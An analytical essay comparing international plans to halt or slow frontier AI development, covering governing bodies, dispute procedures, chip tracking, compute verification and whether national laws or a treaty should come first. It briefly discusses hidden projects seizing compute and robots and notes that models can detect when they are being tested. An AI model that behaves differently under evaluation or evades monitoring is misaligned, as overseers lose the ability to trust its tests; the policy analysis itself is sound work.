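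Another participant gave some evidence for that estimate. China has been trying to build its own advanced lithography machine since about 2019. According to press reports he quoted, a team that included former ASML engineers finished a prototype in 2025, but it had not yet produced a working chip, which the government was aiming for in 2028. Meeting that target would mean nearly a decade of work on one part of the supply chain, even with experienced engineers. Countries racing to rebuild might spend far more, but they would have no intact foreign suppliers to buy from.

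The two sides disagree most about hidden projects. One of Plan A's authors imagines 2040 after the chips are gone. In this scenario, people have learned to live with far fewer computers, and negotiations over restarting AI have stalled. A secret project is a few years from automating AI research, and there are no huge legal data centres to outweigh it.

The critic thinks Plan A would be more exposed to a secret AI project. Under Plan A, someone who secretly built a smarter AI could try to take over some of the enormous legal clusters and connect the AI to a large number of existing robots. Without those clusters and robots, the project would have to build its own factories, which other countries would probably notice. He also believes that AI chips mostly wear out after about five years, so a hidden cluster might not last long without new chips.

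Dismantling would be very expensive, and governments would have to compensate the companies. The critic guesses that the initial stock market fall under Plan A would be 30–50% as large as under his proposal, because investors could not be sure the opening stop would ever end. One of Plan A's defenders objects that even a very slow restart would not make up for the research people could have done with more capable AI during the deal.

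A long halt might also be safer to end if fewer chips remained. A reader of the scenario suggests that hidden chips would become rarer as they broke, as owners sold them to government buy-back schemes and as people who felt guilty reported them. Governments could then deliberately restart AI development with much less computing power than the world has now, which would limit the speed of development even if the agreement later failed.

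## Who would decide and inspect

A deal can also break down if its members disagree about what an inspector finds. PauseAI would have a world agency decide what to do next, and MIRI would leave that to two governments. ControlAI would set up several international bodies, and Plan A would have national regulators monitor each other.

### The proposed bodies

PauseAI models its agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Every member of the United Nations would sign the treaty. The agency would issue permits and hold regular meetings on progress in safety research, but PauseAI does not specify a voting rule or a procedure for disputes. The agency would be much more powerful than the IAEA because it would do the licensing itself in every country, whereas the IAEA inspects reactors that national governments license.

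MIRI's agreement has two bodies, an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The Council starts with the United States and China as its only members and can admit others. It approves special inspections, sets the budget, which its members pay, and appoints a Director-General for a four-year term. The Director-General runs the Technical Body, whose staff track chips, check how owners use them, classify research and test models. The Council acts only by consensus, and any member can veto a decision of the Technical Body. Other countries can suggest changes and attend a review conference every three years, but have no vote. Scher and colleagues want few governments to have a say in the rules so that those governments can change them quickly.

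They also expect the United States and China to trust their own intelligence services more than any international body. Each country would therefore run its own verification, as the superpowers did under the START treaties, and the Technical Body would have to share everything it learns with both.

MIRI's earlier treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, shares power more widely. All parties meet at least once a year, with one vote each, and elect ten of the fifteen members of an executive council. The permanent members of the UN Security Council hold the other five seats but have no veto. Ten members make a quorum and most decisions need a simple majority. Six countries could therefore change the training limits against the wishes of both the United States and China, and neither seems likely to sign a treaty that allows this.

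ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* proposes an international commission to oversee the rules, a tribunal to judge disputes and a joint research facility. Tolga Bilge and Andrea Miotti, who helped write it, had each proposed such a facility before, Bilge in a draft treaty and Miotti as co-author of *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). MAGIC would gather the world's leading AI experts in a single secure facility with the sole right to do research above a set level of capability. Advanced development everywhere else would stop immediately, though outside researchers could still study fundamental safety problems.

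Plan A has no world regulator. Each government regulates its own companies, and auditors from the other side check the data centres. An American official could see what Alibaba was doing but could not order it to stop. Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, calls the remaining countries "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would need the fewest new institutions because it relies on public AI safety institutes.

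### Who may change the limits and who may build

| Plan | Who may change the limits | Who may build more advanced general AI during the halt | Who settles a disputed finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Not specified | Nobody, unless its safety is guaranteed | Not specified |
| MIRI's agreement | The US and China together; the Director-General alone for 30 days | Nobody | The US and China together |
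| MIRI's earlier treaty | A majority of the fifteen-member council | Nobody | The same council |
| ControlAI | The international commission | One international laboratory, short of superintelligence | The tribunal |
| Plan A | The US and China, by negotiation | Many companies, below a shared ceiling | The two governments, if necessary their leaders |

The consensus rule in MIRI's agreement makes the limits hard to raise, as MIRI intends, but also hard to lower. A fixed limit permits more capable AI every year as training methods improve, so either government could weaken the halt just by refusing to lower the limit. The Director-General can lower a limit immediately when waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve it.

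Plan A has a similar problem with new training techniques, which seem to be legal until both countries agree to ban them. The ceiling on capabilities, by contrast, stays in place if they disagree, because it rises only when both raise it.

MIRI and ControlAI disagree mainly about when to set up a joint laboratory. Scher and colleagues reject one as a substitute for a halt, because researchers in an international project would know no better than those at a company how to align advanced AI. But they suggest that a globally monitored development project could be one of the conditions for lifting the restrictions. ControlAI would set up its laboratory while the restrictions were still in force.

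### An unexplained surge at a data centre

Inspectors might find that a declared American data centre with 100,000 H100s is doing far more computing than its stated work requires, and that the operator can't explain why. The cause might be a faulty meter, a week of heavy chatbot use or a banned training run. At 40% of full speed, the site could exceed MIRI's training limit in about seven hours and PauseAI's in three days.

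Under MIRI's agreement, the Technical Body would notify both governments. If the body could not be sure that the chips were doing only permitted work, the operator would have to switch them off, perhaps within hours. But the United States could veto the shutdown and keep its own data centre running.

China could then raise a formal concern. The United States would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. Scher and colleagues adapted this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and they say even five may be too long. In five days the site could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, seventeen times the training limit. If the explanation did not satisfy China, the case would go to the Executive Council, which could demand more monitoring or make the owner give up the chips. The Council decides by consensus, so the United States would have to agree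 to a ruling against itself. As a last resort, the agreement permits China to act alone.

Challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, have the same weakness, because the United States could refuse to approve one on its own territory. Once the Council approves an inspection, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and officials may meanwhile watch the site and search anyone who leaves. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which MIRI took as its model, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and the accused country can't vote. MIRI's earlier treaty also avoids the problem, because a majority of its council can approve an inspection.

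Countries may not request inspections even when inspections are hard to block. No country requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, probably in part because a public accusation can damage relations and prompt a counter-accusation.

MIRI's agreement has a better rule, but only for medium-sized training runs, which cannot start unless inspectors from both countries approve them. If governments applied the same rule to unexplained activity, the chips would stay off until both sides were satisfied. Either country could abuse this to shut down its rival's lawful data centres, so the agreement would also need a deadline for releasing the chips and perhaps compensation for false alarms. These drawbacks seem acceptable because a banned run could finish in an afternoon.

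PauseAI's inspectors would presumably report to the agency, but its outline does not cover what happens after that. If the agency copied the IAEA's procedure, the report would go to a board of 35 countries. The board could refer the case to the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. This process can take years. An Iranian opposition group revealed the undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The IAEA's board formally found Iran in breach of its obligations in September 2005, and the Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006.

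Under ControlAI's plan, the American regulator would probably act first, because it would license the data centre. If other countries thought it was protecting an American company, they could turn to the commission, and the tribunal could settle the dispute. None of the other three plans has a separate court, which is an advantage when the accused is a great power. But a fair hearing takes time, so it would be very important whether the chips stayed off until the tribunal ruled.

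Under Plan A, China would see the surge at about the same time as the United States. The American regulator would question the operator, and Chinese officials could press for a shutdown but not order one. If the regulators could not agree, the dispute would go to the two leaders, who might settle it in one phone call or fail to settle it.

### Plan A without a decision procedure

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A is an incomplete deal. The scenario explains at length how governments would monitor every data centre and how they could destroy one another's chips, but it includes almost nothing on how they would settle a disagreement before destroying chips.

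The critic's main example is a dispute set in 2031 in the scenario. A Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. The method could be very valuable, but regulators rely on studying models before release, and a model that gained new abilities afterwards would undermine those checks. The method would also help covert projects. The Chinese regulators think it is fine, while the Americans want to ban it. The President calls Xi Jinping, they bargain, threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In the scenario, countries generally ban a practice when a majority, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe.

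The critic thinks an agreement should depend less on raw power than this. He points to the World Trade Organization, whose dispute system is meant to reach different results than a contest of power would. He also sees no reason to expect a group dominated by its strongest members to decide wisely. A better procedure would be hard to write, because Beijing would tend to reject any tie-breaking rule that suited Washington. Friedman likewise asks who would set the capability thresholds and who would inspect infrastructure linked to the military.

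One of Plan A's authors replied that the AI Futures Project had debated how much structure to impose and still thought it had chosen well. He thought openness and the threat of mutual destruction would significantly improve on the present even without a formal procedure.

The critic answered that governments might refuse to sign without a procedure. The danger from AI is diffuse and uncertain, whereas a leader who accepts Plan A definitely puts the economy at a rival's mercy. The rival might also use that power for reasons unrelated to AI safety. For example, if China came to depend less on AI chips than the United States did, it could gain by destroying everyone's. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect incoming missiles, but experts would have to judge whether an AI project had become dangerous, and they often disagree.

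The critic is right that the gap makes Plan A harder to accept. But the World Trade Organization is a weak example, because its appeals body stopped working in 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow had no court either, and left disputes to commissions in which both sides had to agree. In 1983, American intelligence found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty survived, although the Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989.

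A six-year dispute over a radar was tolerable, but an AI project could do a lot of damage in six weeks. Plan A could probably manage without a court if it had a rule on whether a disputed activity must stop while the governments argue. If the rule required a stop, work on the new learning method in the 2031 story would be suspended before the President picked up the phone.

### Too much power in one place

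If only one laboratory were allowed to build advanced AI, it would have no competitor to expose its mistakes, and whoever controlled it would control the most capable AI in the world. The MAGIC proposal relies on collective control by member countries and on tight security. ControlAI's plan also assigns research, oversight of the rules and the judging of disputes to three separate bodies. This would help against a director who ignored the rules, but less if the same few governments dominated all three bodies.

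A joint AI laboratory could meet the same resistance as an earlier plan for atomic energy, especially from the country that thinks it is ahead. In 1946, the United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, with no veto to protect a country that broke the rules. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it expected the Americans and their allies to dominate the authority. The IAEA, founded in 1957, was a much weaker body that left reactors and weapons under national control.

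MIRI's agreement gives two governments great power over everyone else's computing, though it creates no new AI for anyone to seize. The Technical Body may require switches that let the Executive Council disable chips remotely. The consensus rule would stop either government from using the Council against the other, or from using it alone against a third country, but the voting rules would not stop the two from acting together against a country with no vote. MIRI replies that a company with an aligned superintelligence would be worse. That is a reason to prefer the agreement to the present race, but not much of a reason to prefer this council to the broader one in the earlier treaty.

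Plan A tries hardest to avoid this problem, by spreading advanced AI among many companies in several countries. But inspectors would need access to the companies' data centres, and the critic who called Plan A half a deal fears that governments would use this access to spy on people. By 2040, most business plans, engineering designs and political strategies would pass through those data centres.

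The plan offers some privacy through zero data retention, meaning a company doesn't store what its users write. According to the same critique, the plan caps computing with full protection of this kind at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million could run with partial protection, and 100 billion with none. If all three categories were full, only about one chip in a million would offer full privacy. The critic also found little to stop a government from dropping even that protection once it had access.

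In reply, the AI Futures Project said that surveillance would be worse under every other option it had considered except Plan S, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about it. It was also willing to protect a much larger share of use and to drop its ban on new models with public weights, and said Plan A would still work with those changes. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, argues that regulating chips would have little effect on the balance between freedom and oppression. It notes that an H100 costs about $40,000, so nobody would need a licence for a phone or a laptop. That should reassure people who worry about their own devices, but most of them would still send their questions to a data centre.

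Another participant in the discussion doubted that any plan short of Plan S could avoid concentrating power. He argued that every plan that protects the public has a nearly identical version that gives more power to the governments and companies carrying it out, and that they would always have reason to choose that version. China, for instance, could sign Plan A without the privacy rules. He conceded that voters who watched closely and insisted on safeguards could in theory prevent this, but he was very pessimistic about whether they would.

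His argument is too sweeping, since governments sometimes accept limits on their own power, but he identifies a real weakness in Plan A. Each superpower has a strong interest in checking that the other isn't training forbidden AI, but little reason to check that the other respects its citizens' privacy. The plan would be stronger if independent courts or auditors in each country could check how the inspectors use their access, though it is hard to see who could make Beijing allow that.

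## What each plan assumes can be verified

A procedure for settling disputes is of little use unless inspectors can find violations. Depending on the plan, they would have to establish where AI chips are, what the chips are doing, whether anyone is pursuing banned research, or what a finished model can do. Governments could start counting chips almost at once, but nobody has a reliable way to detect research that can be done on paper.

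| Plan | Where the chips are | What they are doing | Banned research | What a finished model can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Large clusters | Size of training runs | Only if governments later limit publication | Exam scores and dangerous capabilities |
| MIRI | Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Training or running models; methods used in approved runs | Essential | Minor; officials can pause an approved run |
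| ControlAI | Data centres above about 100 H100s | Size of training runs; whether AI is improving AI | No general ban | Safety cases and a comparison with remote workers |
| Plan A | Nearly all AI chips | All activity in research clusters | Methods the governments agree to ban | Whether a model is below the shared ceiling |
| Conditional treaty | Enough to find developers above the threshold | Size of training runs | No ban | Essential |
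| Aguirre | Systems above about 1,000 H100s | Total compute and running speed | No ban | Autonomy, generality and intelligence |

### Where the chips are

New chips are easier to track than those already sold. Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, the United States and China would order the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and auditors in the factories would check where the chips went. For chips already sold, inspectors would start with the giant data centres, which are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as power plants produce. They would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Plan A estimates that these methods would locate 98.5% of existing chips.

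In the July 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says he expects about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress to be in large data centres owned by big companies. This is an estimate of how concentrated the chips are, while the 98.5% is an estimate of the share of chips inspectors could find.

The remaining 1% includes home computers and small companies' servers, which Plan A would mostly leave alone. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run on scattered machines has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which is more than any government could recruit in secret.

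Customer records are less reliable than the 98.5% suggests. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000. The original sales records for all these chips would lead inspectors to the wrong owner.

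Smuggling on this scale doesn't refute Plan A's estimate, though. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029. If every chip in Epoch AI's median estimate were still missing by then, they would make up 0.33% of the total, or 0.8% using the high estimate. Both figures are below Plan A's 1.5%, although neither includes smuggling after 2025.

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's stock, because an unmonitored cluster is no less powerful when someone builds a larger one elsewhere. They also reject voluntary declarations, because each government would assume that the other was holding chips back. Their agreement would combine sales records with compulsory reporting, intelligence, electricity monitoring, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers. They think large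 secret state facilities probably don't exist yet but could appear once governments understand what is at stake, which is a good reason to start counting chips early.

Smuggling is another problem, Kokotajlo says in the interview. The Chinese government might sincerely want a deal but be unable to prove it, because it doesn't know where all the chips in China are. For a deal to work, he says, the government has to know this and be able to show the chips to the Americans. He would therefore either enforce the export controls properly or repeal them. Each government could also start a register of its own country's chips now, without waiting for a treaty.

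### How far could a hidden project get?

Plan A's authors worked through a secret Chinese project in detail, estimating how much power it would need, how many chips it could get and how quickly it would progress. In this branch of the scenario it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. About half of the world's 200 million are doing AI research and development, so the legal projects have 200 research chips for every hidden one:

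500,000 ÷ (200,000,000 × ½) = 1/200

The 500,000 hidden chips are 0.25% of the world's total, while the untracked 1.5% would be 3 million. Both figures can be right, because untracked chips would be scattered among many owners and countries, and a single secret project would probably get only some of them. The paper also estimates that if China started diverting chips a year before the deal, and the United States carried out its side competently, China could acquire 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence. That would be 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 1.5 million, so 500,000 is towards the low end. But the median doesn't account for the chance that someone later discovers the project.

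Astral Codex Ten applies the 98.5% figure to each country separately. By Tom Davidson's figures, the United States has 80% of the world's compute before the deal and China has 8%. If 1.5% of each country's chips went missing, China could have 240,000 hidden H100-equivalents and the United States 2.4 million, so Chinese negotiators would have good reason to demand a more thorough count in the United States.

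Astral Codex Ten reports that a project with the missing 1.5% would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, because AI research depends on experiments and a project with few chips can run few of them. A rough calculation using the authors' rule of thumb, that ten times the compute means five times the speed, gives a similar result. If all the legal research chips together would take one year, a fraction *r* of them would take about (1/*r*)^0.7 years, since 10^0.7 is about 5. With 3 million chips, *r* is 3% and the project would take about 12 years.

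The table repeats the calculation for three sizes of hidden project and for weaker links between compute and speed.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Ten times the compute is 5 times as fast | 3 times as fast | Twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 41 years | 13 years | 5 years |
| 1.5 million | 19 years | 7 years | 4 years |
| 3 million | 12 years | 5 years | 3 years |

A sixfold increase in the number of hidden chips cuts the time for the smallest project from 41 years to 12. The result is most sensitive to how strongly compute limits progress. If ten times the compute only doubles the speed, the same project's time falls from 41 years to 5. The starting point also matters, because no single company would have all the legal research chips. If a company with a fifth of them could finish in a year, the project with 500,000 chips would need 13 years under the paper's rule.

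Some people think a small project could move quickly. Kokotajlo replies that if 100,000 chips in a basement could produce superintelligence within two years, the huge legal data centres could do it in a few months, and the present race would be even more frightening. He is right that this strengthens the case for some kind of agreement, but it doesn't strengthen the case for Plan A in particular, because Plan A relies on hidden projects being slow. If compute mattered less, MIRI's concern with the absolute number of chips would make more sense than a comparison with the legal total.

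A reader of Plan A raised the most worrying case, in which somebody finds a method as efficient as the human brain. By one common estimate, a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly as many as one H100, so a cluster of 1.5 million could run more than a million artificial minds. One of the plan's authors answered that Plan A holds back algorithms for this reason. The reader then asked what would stop the project from rediscovering methods that everyone else had agreed not to use. The estimate of more than a decade assumes that the project would not find a very good one.

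A hidden project becomes more dangerous over time unless detection improves. Kokotajlo thinks it would pose little threat for a couple of years but could do "all sorts of things" over decades. The authors are very confident that no such project exists by 2040 in the scenario, because lie detectors and monitoring have improved by then, and they think someone would very likely have found one of that size anyway. MIRI and ControlAI want longer halts, with no growing legal projects to stay ahead of a hidden one, so their plans depend even more on good detection.

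### What the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they still need to find out what its chips are doing. The simplest useful check is whether the chips are training a new model or only running a finished one. Both MIRI's agreement and Plan A's opening stop would start with this check. Inspectors would need to do it on site because, as Scher and colleagues point out, technology for checking chips remotely is at an early stage and owners could probably get around it.

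More detailed rules require more detailed evidence. The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes one way for rival governments to collect it without seeing each other's secrets:

1. Small devices on the cables between servers capture the data that passes through and compute a digital fingerprint of each piece.
2. The foreign inspectors receive the fingerprints, while the owner keeps the data.
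3. The inspectors later pick fingerprints at random, and the owner has to put the matching data into a sealed computer system.
4. That system checks the data, repeats some of the work and gives only the answer the two sides agreed on beforehand, such as whether the model was on an approved list.

Random checks can be effective because inspectors need to catch only one of a cheat's violations. If one job in a thousand broke the rules, a random sample of 3,000 jobs would have a 95% chance of including at least one violation. The draft's checks are meant to deter cheating by making the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, greater than the expected gain. That standard is much easier to meet than preventing every violation, but it requires the loss to be large, so the monitoring is worth little if nobody acts on a finding.

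False alarms are a serious difficulty. A fingerprint might fail to match because somebody cheated, because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory, or because the checking software misjudged an unusual case. The agreement would soon collapse if governments treated every mismatch as a violation, but a cheat would have a ready excuse if they got used to blaming faults. The author therefore wants tests to establish how often innocent errors happen, and an agreed series of follow-up investigations that always ends by attributing a mismatch to either error or malice.

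None of this is ready for use. The author expects other researchers to look for flaws in the design on paper before anyone tries to defeat the system in a laboratory. The system is supposed to work with existing AI chips and, at least in principle, with parts that companies already sell, so governments could install it in weeks or months. But they would also need guards, cameras and random inspections of the equipment, because no known seal or sensor is reliable enough on its own to reveal tampering by a powerful state.

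According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's monitoring technology is one to two years away, and Friedman reports that, by the plan's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist yet. Two years is a long time if Kokotajlo is right that AI research has an even chance of being fully automated by the end of 2028. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written by a group that builds such tools, lists network taps, power monitors and proofs that data has been securely erased among the technologies that various schemes still need. Amodo also wants companies and governments to say which claims they most need to check, because some tools can verify only one kind of claim. Governments could do this before they sign any agreement.

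Plan A estimates that the equipment would be cheap. 80,000 Hours puts the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars and the added cost at perhaps 0.1–1% of each new data centre, or $10–100 million for one that costs $10 billion. These are engineering estimates for a system that nobody has deployed, but they are plausible because the monitors would watch the chips' traffic rather than replace the chips. Spread over 200 million H100-equivalents, $5 billion would be $25 each, while Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100. Even a tenfold overrun would be affordable. The working draft suggests that governments and companies would accept a cost below 10%, and ideally below 1%, so Plan A's estimate is within even the stricter target.

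The draft is less encouraging for plans that rely on compute totals. Its author expects that a model's total training FLOP, or the split between training and running models, would reveal too little to prevent covert development. PauseAI, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty and Aguirre all use total compute to decide which models to restrict, so inspectors might need much more detailed records than those rules suggest. Aguirre would also enforce his caps through security features in the chips. That could work well within one country, but the draft treats every chip from a rival's supply chain as untrustworthy, even after inspection. By that standard, China could not rely on security features in an American chip.

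ControlAI's ban on AI improving AI would be even harder to check. The author considers the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the most difficult violation to catch, and a company would be doing this if it quietly used its legal coding agents for AI research. Inspectors would have to know what the agents were writing as well as which model was running. MIRI's agreement has the same difficulty wherever people use permitted models for banned research.

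Friedman objects to Plan A's supporters calling any such system "trustless". Each government would still have to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and the rules for judging evidence. It would also have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying. The fingerprint design would reduce the risk of spying, but it can't correct a false declaration about a data centre the inspectors have never seen.

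### Research that needs few chips

MIRI's plan depends most on detecting banned research, but Scher and colleagues are less confident about this than about verifying the plan's limits on training. They say those limits are practical to verify because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. They say only that detecting banned research is helped by how few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. MIRI has also conceded that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private.

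The agreement therefore relies mainly on people. Governments would interview researchers, protect and encourage whistleblowers, and use their intelligence services. Scher and colleagues want these checks to be as unintrusive as possible. Interviewing a few thousand people would be manageable, but covering tens of thousands in several countries, some of them working for the state, would be much harder.

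Inspectors would also have some physical evidence, because an unfamiliar method in a monitored training run would suggest that somebody had done banned research. This should work best for ideas that need large experiments. It would miss theoretical work and experiments below the reporting limit. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion, the critic who favoured restricting publication said that some researchers outside the big companies need almost no computing power. He meant people whose work he considers relatively safe, but a rival's theorists could be just as hard to detect.

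A single insider can expose an enormous secret programme, but it may take many years for one to come forward. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, but Western governments learned how large it was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its leading scientists, defected in 1989, fourteen years after the ban on such weapons took effect. If AI methods improve threefold each year, even a two-year delay would allow a ninefold gain.

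Plan A is easier to verify because it allows most research and requires companies to publish it. Kokotajlo imagines a public website with live records of each research cluster's work, so that rival companies and foreign governments can raise the alarm at once. He thinks this would be more effective than monthly audits, which would leave companies unwatched between visits. He also thinks auditors might not recognise a dangerous project that looked like alignment research, while experts at a rival company would be more likely to notice. But inspectors would still need to monitor the chips to make sure the published record was complete, so Plan A still depends on technology that isn't ready.

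### What a finished model can do

Of these plans, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty relies most on tests of finished models, which it would use to trigger a pause. ControlAI's safety cases and Plan A's ceiling also require somebody to judge what a model can do. The tests are immature, particularly because models can detect when they are being tested. An international agreement would also have to ensure that inspectors have the right model.

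If a treaty required companies to test whether their models could help people build weapons of mass destruction, inspectors would need to know that the companies were selling the same models they had tested, with the same software around them. The fingerprint system could help with this. Developers would register a fingerprint of every version during and after training, and random checks would show whether a data centre was running an approved one. If the system works, governments could change the tests as the science improves without replacing the monitoring equipment.

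The closest existing practice is the access that outside evaluators gained inside Anthropic and OpenAI in October and November 2026. These evaluators can examine evidence that the public can't see, but a company can still keep much of it out of the published report, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment show.

Inspection between rival states would be much harder. An evaluator at Anthropic can reasonably assume that the US government isn't helping the company deceive it, and Anthropic doesn't have to worry that the evaluator works for a foreign army. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* instead treats the inspected country's government and companies as a single opponent that may be cheating, and the inspecting country's as another that may be trying to steal the models. The evaluators' access shows that a frontier company can let outsiders in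 and keep working, but it is little evidence of whether China would admit American inspectors or believe their reports. A trial of the monitoring devices at one American and one Chinese data centre would be a much better test of what MIRI's agreement and Plan A require.

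## National law first or treaty first

National-first plans take advantage of the fact that a domestic law needs only one willing government. A trial of monitoring devices at an American and a Chinese data centre, by contrast, would need two. Supporters of treaty-first plans answer that a country that restrains its own companies before its rivals agree to do the same will lose its lead and be no safer.

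| Plan | First step | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Any willing country bans superintelligence and licenses large models | International bodies keep the limits in place |
| MIRI | Smaller measures that prepare for an agreement | The US and China sign, other countries join, and inspectors take up to two years to find the smallest clusters |
| PauseAI | A treaty campaign and domestic limits at the same time | A world agency issues permits |
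| Plan A | The US and China make a deal | Most major countries join within a year or two |
| Conditional treaty | Governments sign a treaty | They pause a model if it fails inspection |
| Aguirre | Every country passes licensing and liability laws | An international agreement may raise the compute limits |

ControlAI's order, with national laws before a treaty, is the easiest to start because any parliament can go first. But most countries have no frontier AI company to restrain. Britain has Google DeepMind, whose American owner could move the work to California. A British ban would set an example, but it would not show whether the leading country could withstand the consequences of going first.

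MIRI wants the United States and China to tighten their controls together, in stages. It wants preparations before anyone signs a treaty, but it doesn't think an American halt would be enough without a Chinese one. PauseAI is harder to place because it rejects a unilateral pause but calls for early American laws. Those positions are consistent only if the laws stop short of a pause.

Plan A began as a treaty-first plan, but Daniel Kokotajlo has since changed his mind. In July 2026 he told 80,000 Hours that the United States should regulate its own companies first, see what China does, and propose a treaty if China races ahead recklessly. He was responding to Richard Ngo, who had argued that domestic concerns might drive AI policy more than rivalry does. Kokotajlo agreed that the scenario was too "DC-brained", because it assumed that America could not regulate AI until China did the same.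 Many Americans already want strict rules whatever other countries do.

### The case for a treaty first

The treaty-first argument has three premises:

1. The leading country is only months ahead.
2. Its rivals would carry on if it slowed down alone.
3. A rival that overtook it would gain a dangerous advantage, or would build a system nobody can control.

If all three are true, a country that pauses alone gives up its lead without removing the danger. MIRI estimates that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, which supports the first premise.

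The third premise combines two different fears. Someone who worries about Chinese power has a strong reason to oppose a lone pause, because it could make things worse. MIRI mainly fears that superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it. On that view, the lead is worth very little, and a lone pause, though inadequate, would do no harm and might gain a few months.

Pausing alone could also weaken the leading country's bargaining position, since its rivals would already have what they wanted. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to join him. Ronald Reagan's government kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987.

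### The case for a national law first

Supporters of the opposite order start from these premises:

1. Followers copy much of what the leader does, so they slow down when it does.
2. A domestic law makes an offer credible, because it shows that a government can restrain its own companies.
3. A treaty would need regulators, inspectors and chip records anyway, and a domestic law can create them before negotiations begin.

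If they are right, the leader can slow down, keep part of its lead and enter the talks better prepared.

The second premise is sound. An act of Congress is harder to undo than a president's promise, as the US withdrawal from the 2015 Iran nuclear deal showed. But China may find even a credible offer unattractive, and a US law can't make it accept.

National action has helped produce international agreements before. In 1978, the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, nine years before the Montreal Protocol restricted CFCs internationally. Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the treaty against them followed in 1972. The second case is closer to that of AI because it involved military rivals, but acting first did not ensure compliance, and the Soviet Union cheated on an enormous scale after signing the treaty.

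Congress could also pass limits that take effect only when China adopts matching ones. That would make the American offer credible without giving up the lead, but it would not slow AI development until China acted.

### Illustration: a leader nine months ahead

Suppose American companies are nine months ahead of Chinese ones and a new law slows them to half speed. A Chinese company that makes all its own discoveries continues at full speed. Each month it gains half a month on the Americans, so it catches up in 18 months.

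If the Chinese company has less to copy and slows to three-quarters speed, it gains only a quarter of a month each month. It then needs 36 months. In general,

time to catch up = lead ÷ (follower's speed − leader's speed)

with both speeds measured as fractions of the original pace. The table applies this to other cases. All the numbers are invented.

| Leader's new speed | Follower at full speed | Follower at three-quarters speed | Follower at half speed |
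|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | 36 months | Never | Never; the gap grows |
| Half | 18 months | 36 months | Never |
| Stopped | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months |

A leader that stops completely loses its lead much faster than one that slows down. If the leader stops, even a follower that falls to half speed catches up in a year and a half. This helps explain why MIRI, which wants a full halt, insists on an agreement with China, while Kokotajlo can recommend an American slowdown first.

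It is unclear whether 18 or 36 months would be long enough to negotiate a treaty. The United States and Russia negotiated New START in about a year, but the first START treaty took nine years.

The illustration probably exaggerates the benefit of having less to copy. A follower nine months behind can still copy everything the leader did in those nine months, so it might not slow down at first. If it stayed at full speed for a year, the gap would shrink to three months. At three-quarters speed, it would then take another 12 months to close the rest, catching up after 24 months instead of 36.

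Kokotajlo's proposed first step would require the leading American companies to use 80% of their compute for serving customers and only 20% for research and training, which he thinks now take up perhaps half. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25–50%, about as much as the illustration assumes for the leader. He says inspectors could check it easily because they would only need to know roughly what each data centre is for. More chips would also be available to customers, and prices should fall a little.

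Cutting the research share from half to a fifth would leave researchers with 40% of the compute they would otherwise have. Progress would slow by 47% under the AI Futures Project's rule that ten times the compute means five times the speed, or by 24% if ten times the compute only doubled the speed. Kokotajlo's off-the-cuff range therefore fits his group's other estimates well, although he says he hasn't worked out the proposal in detail.

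### How much do Chinese laboratories copy?

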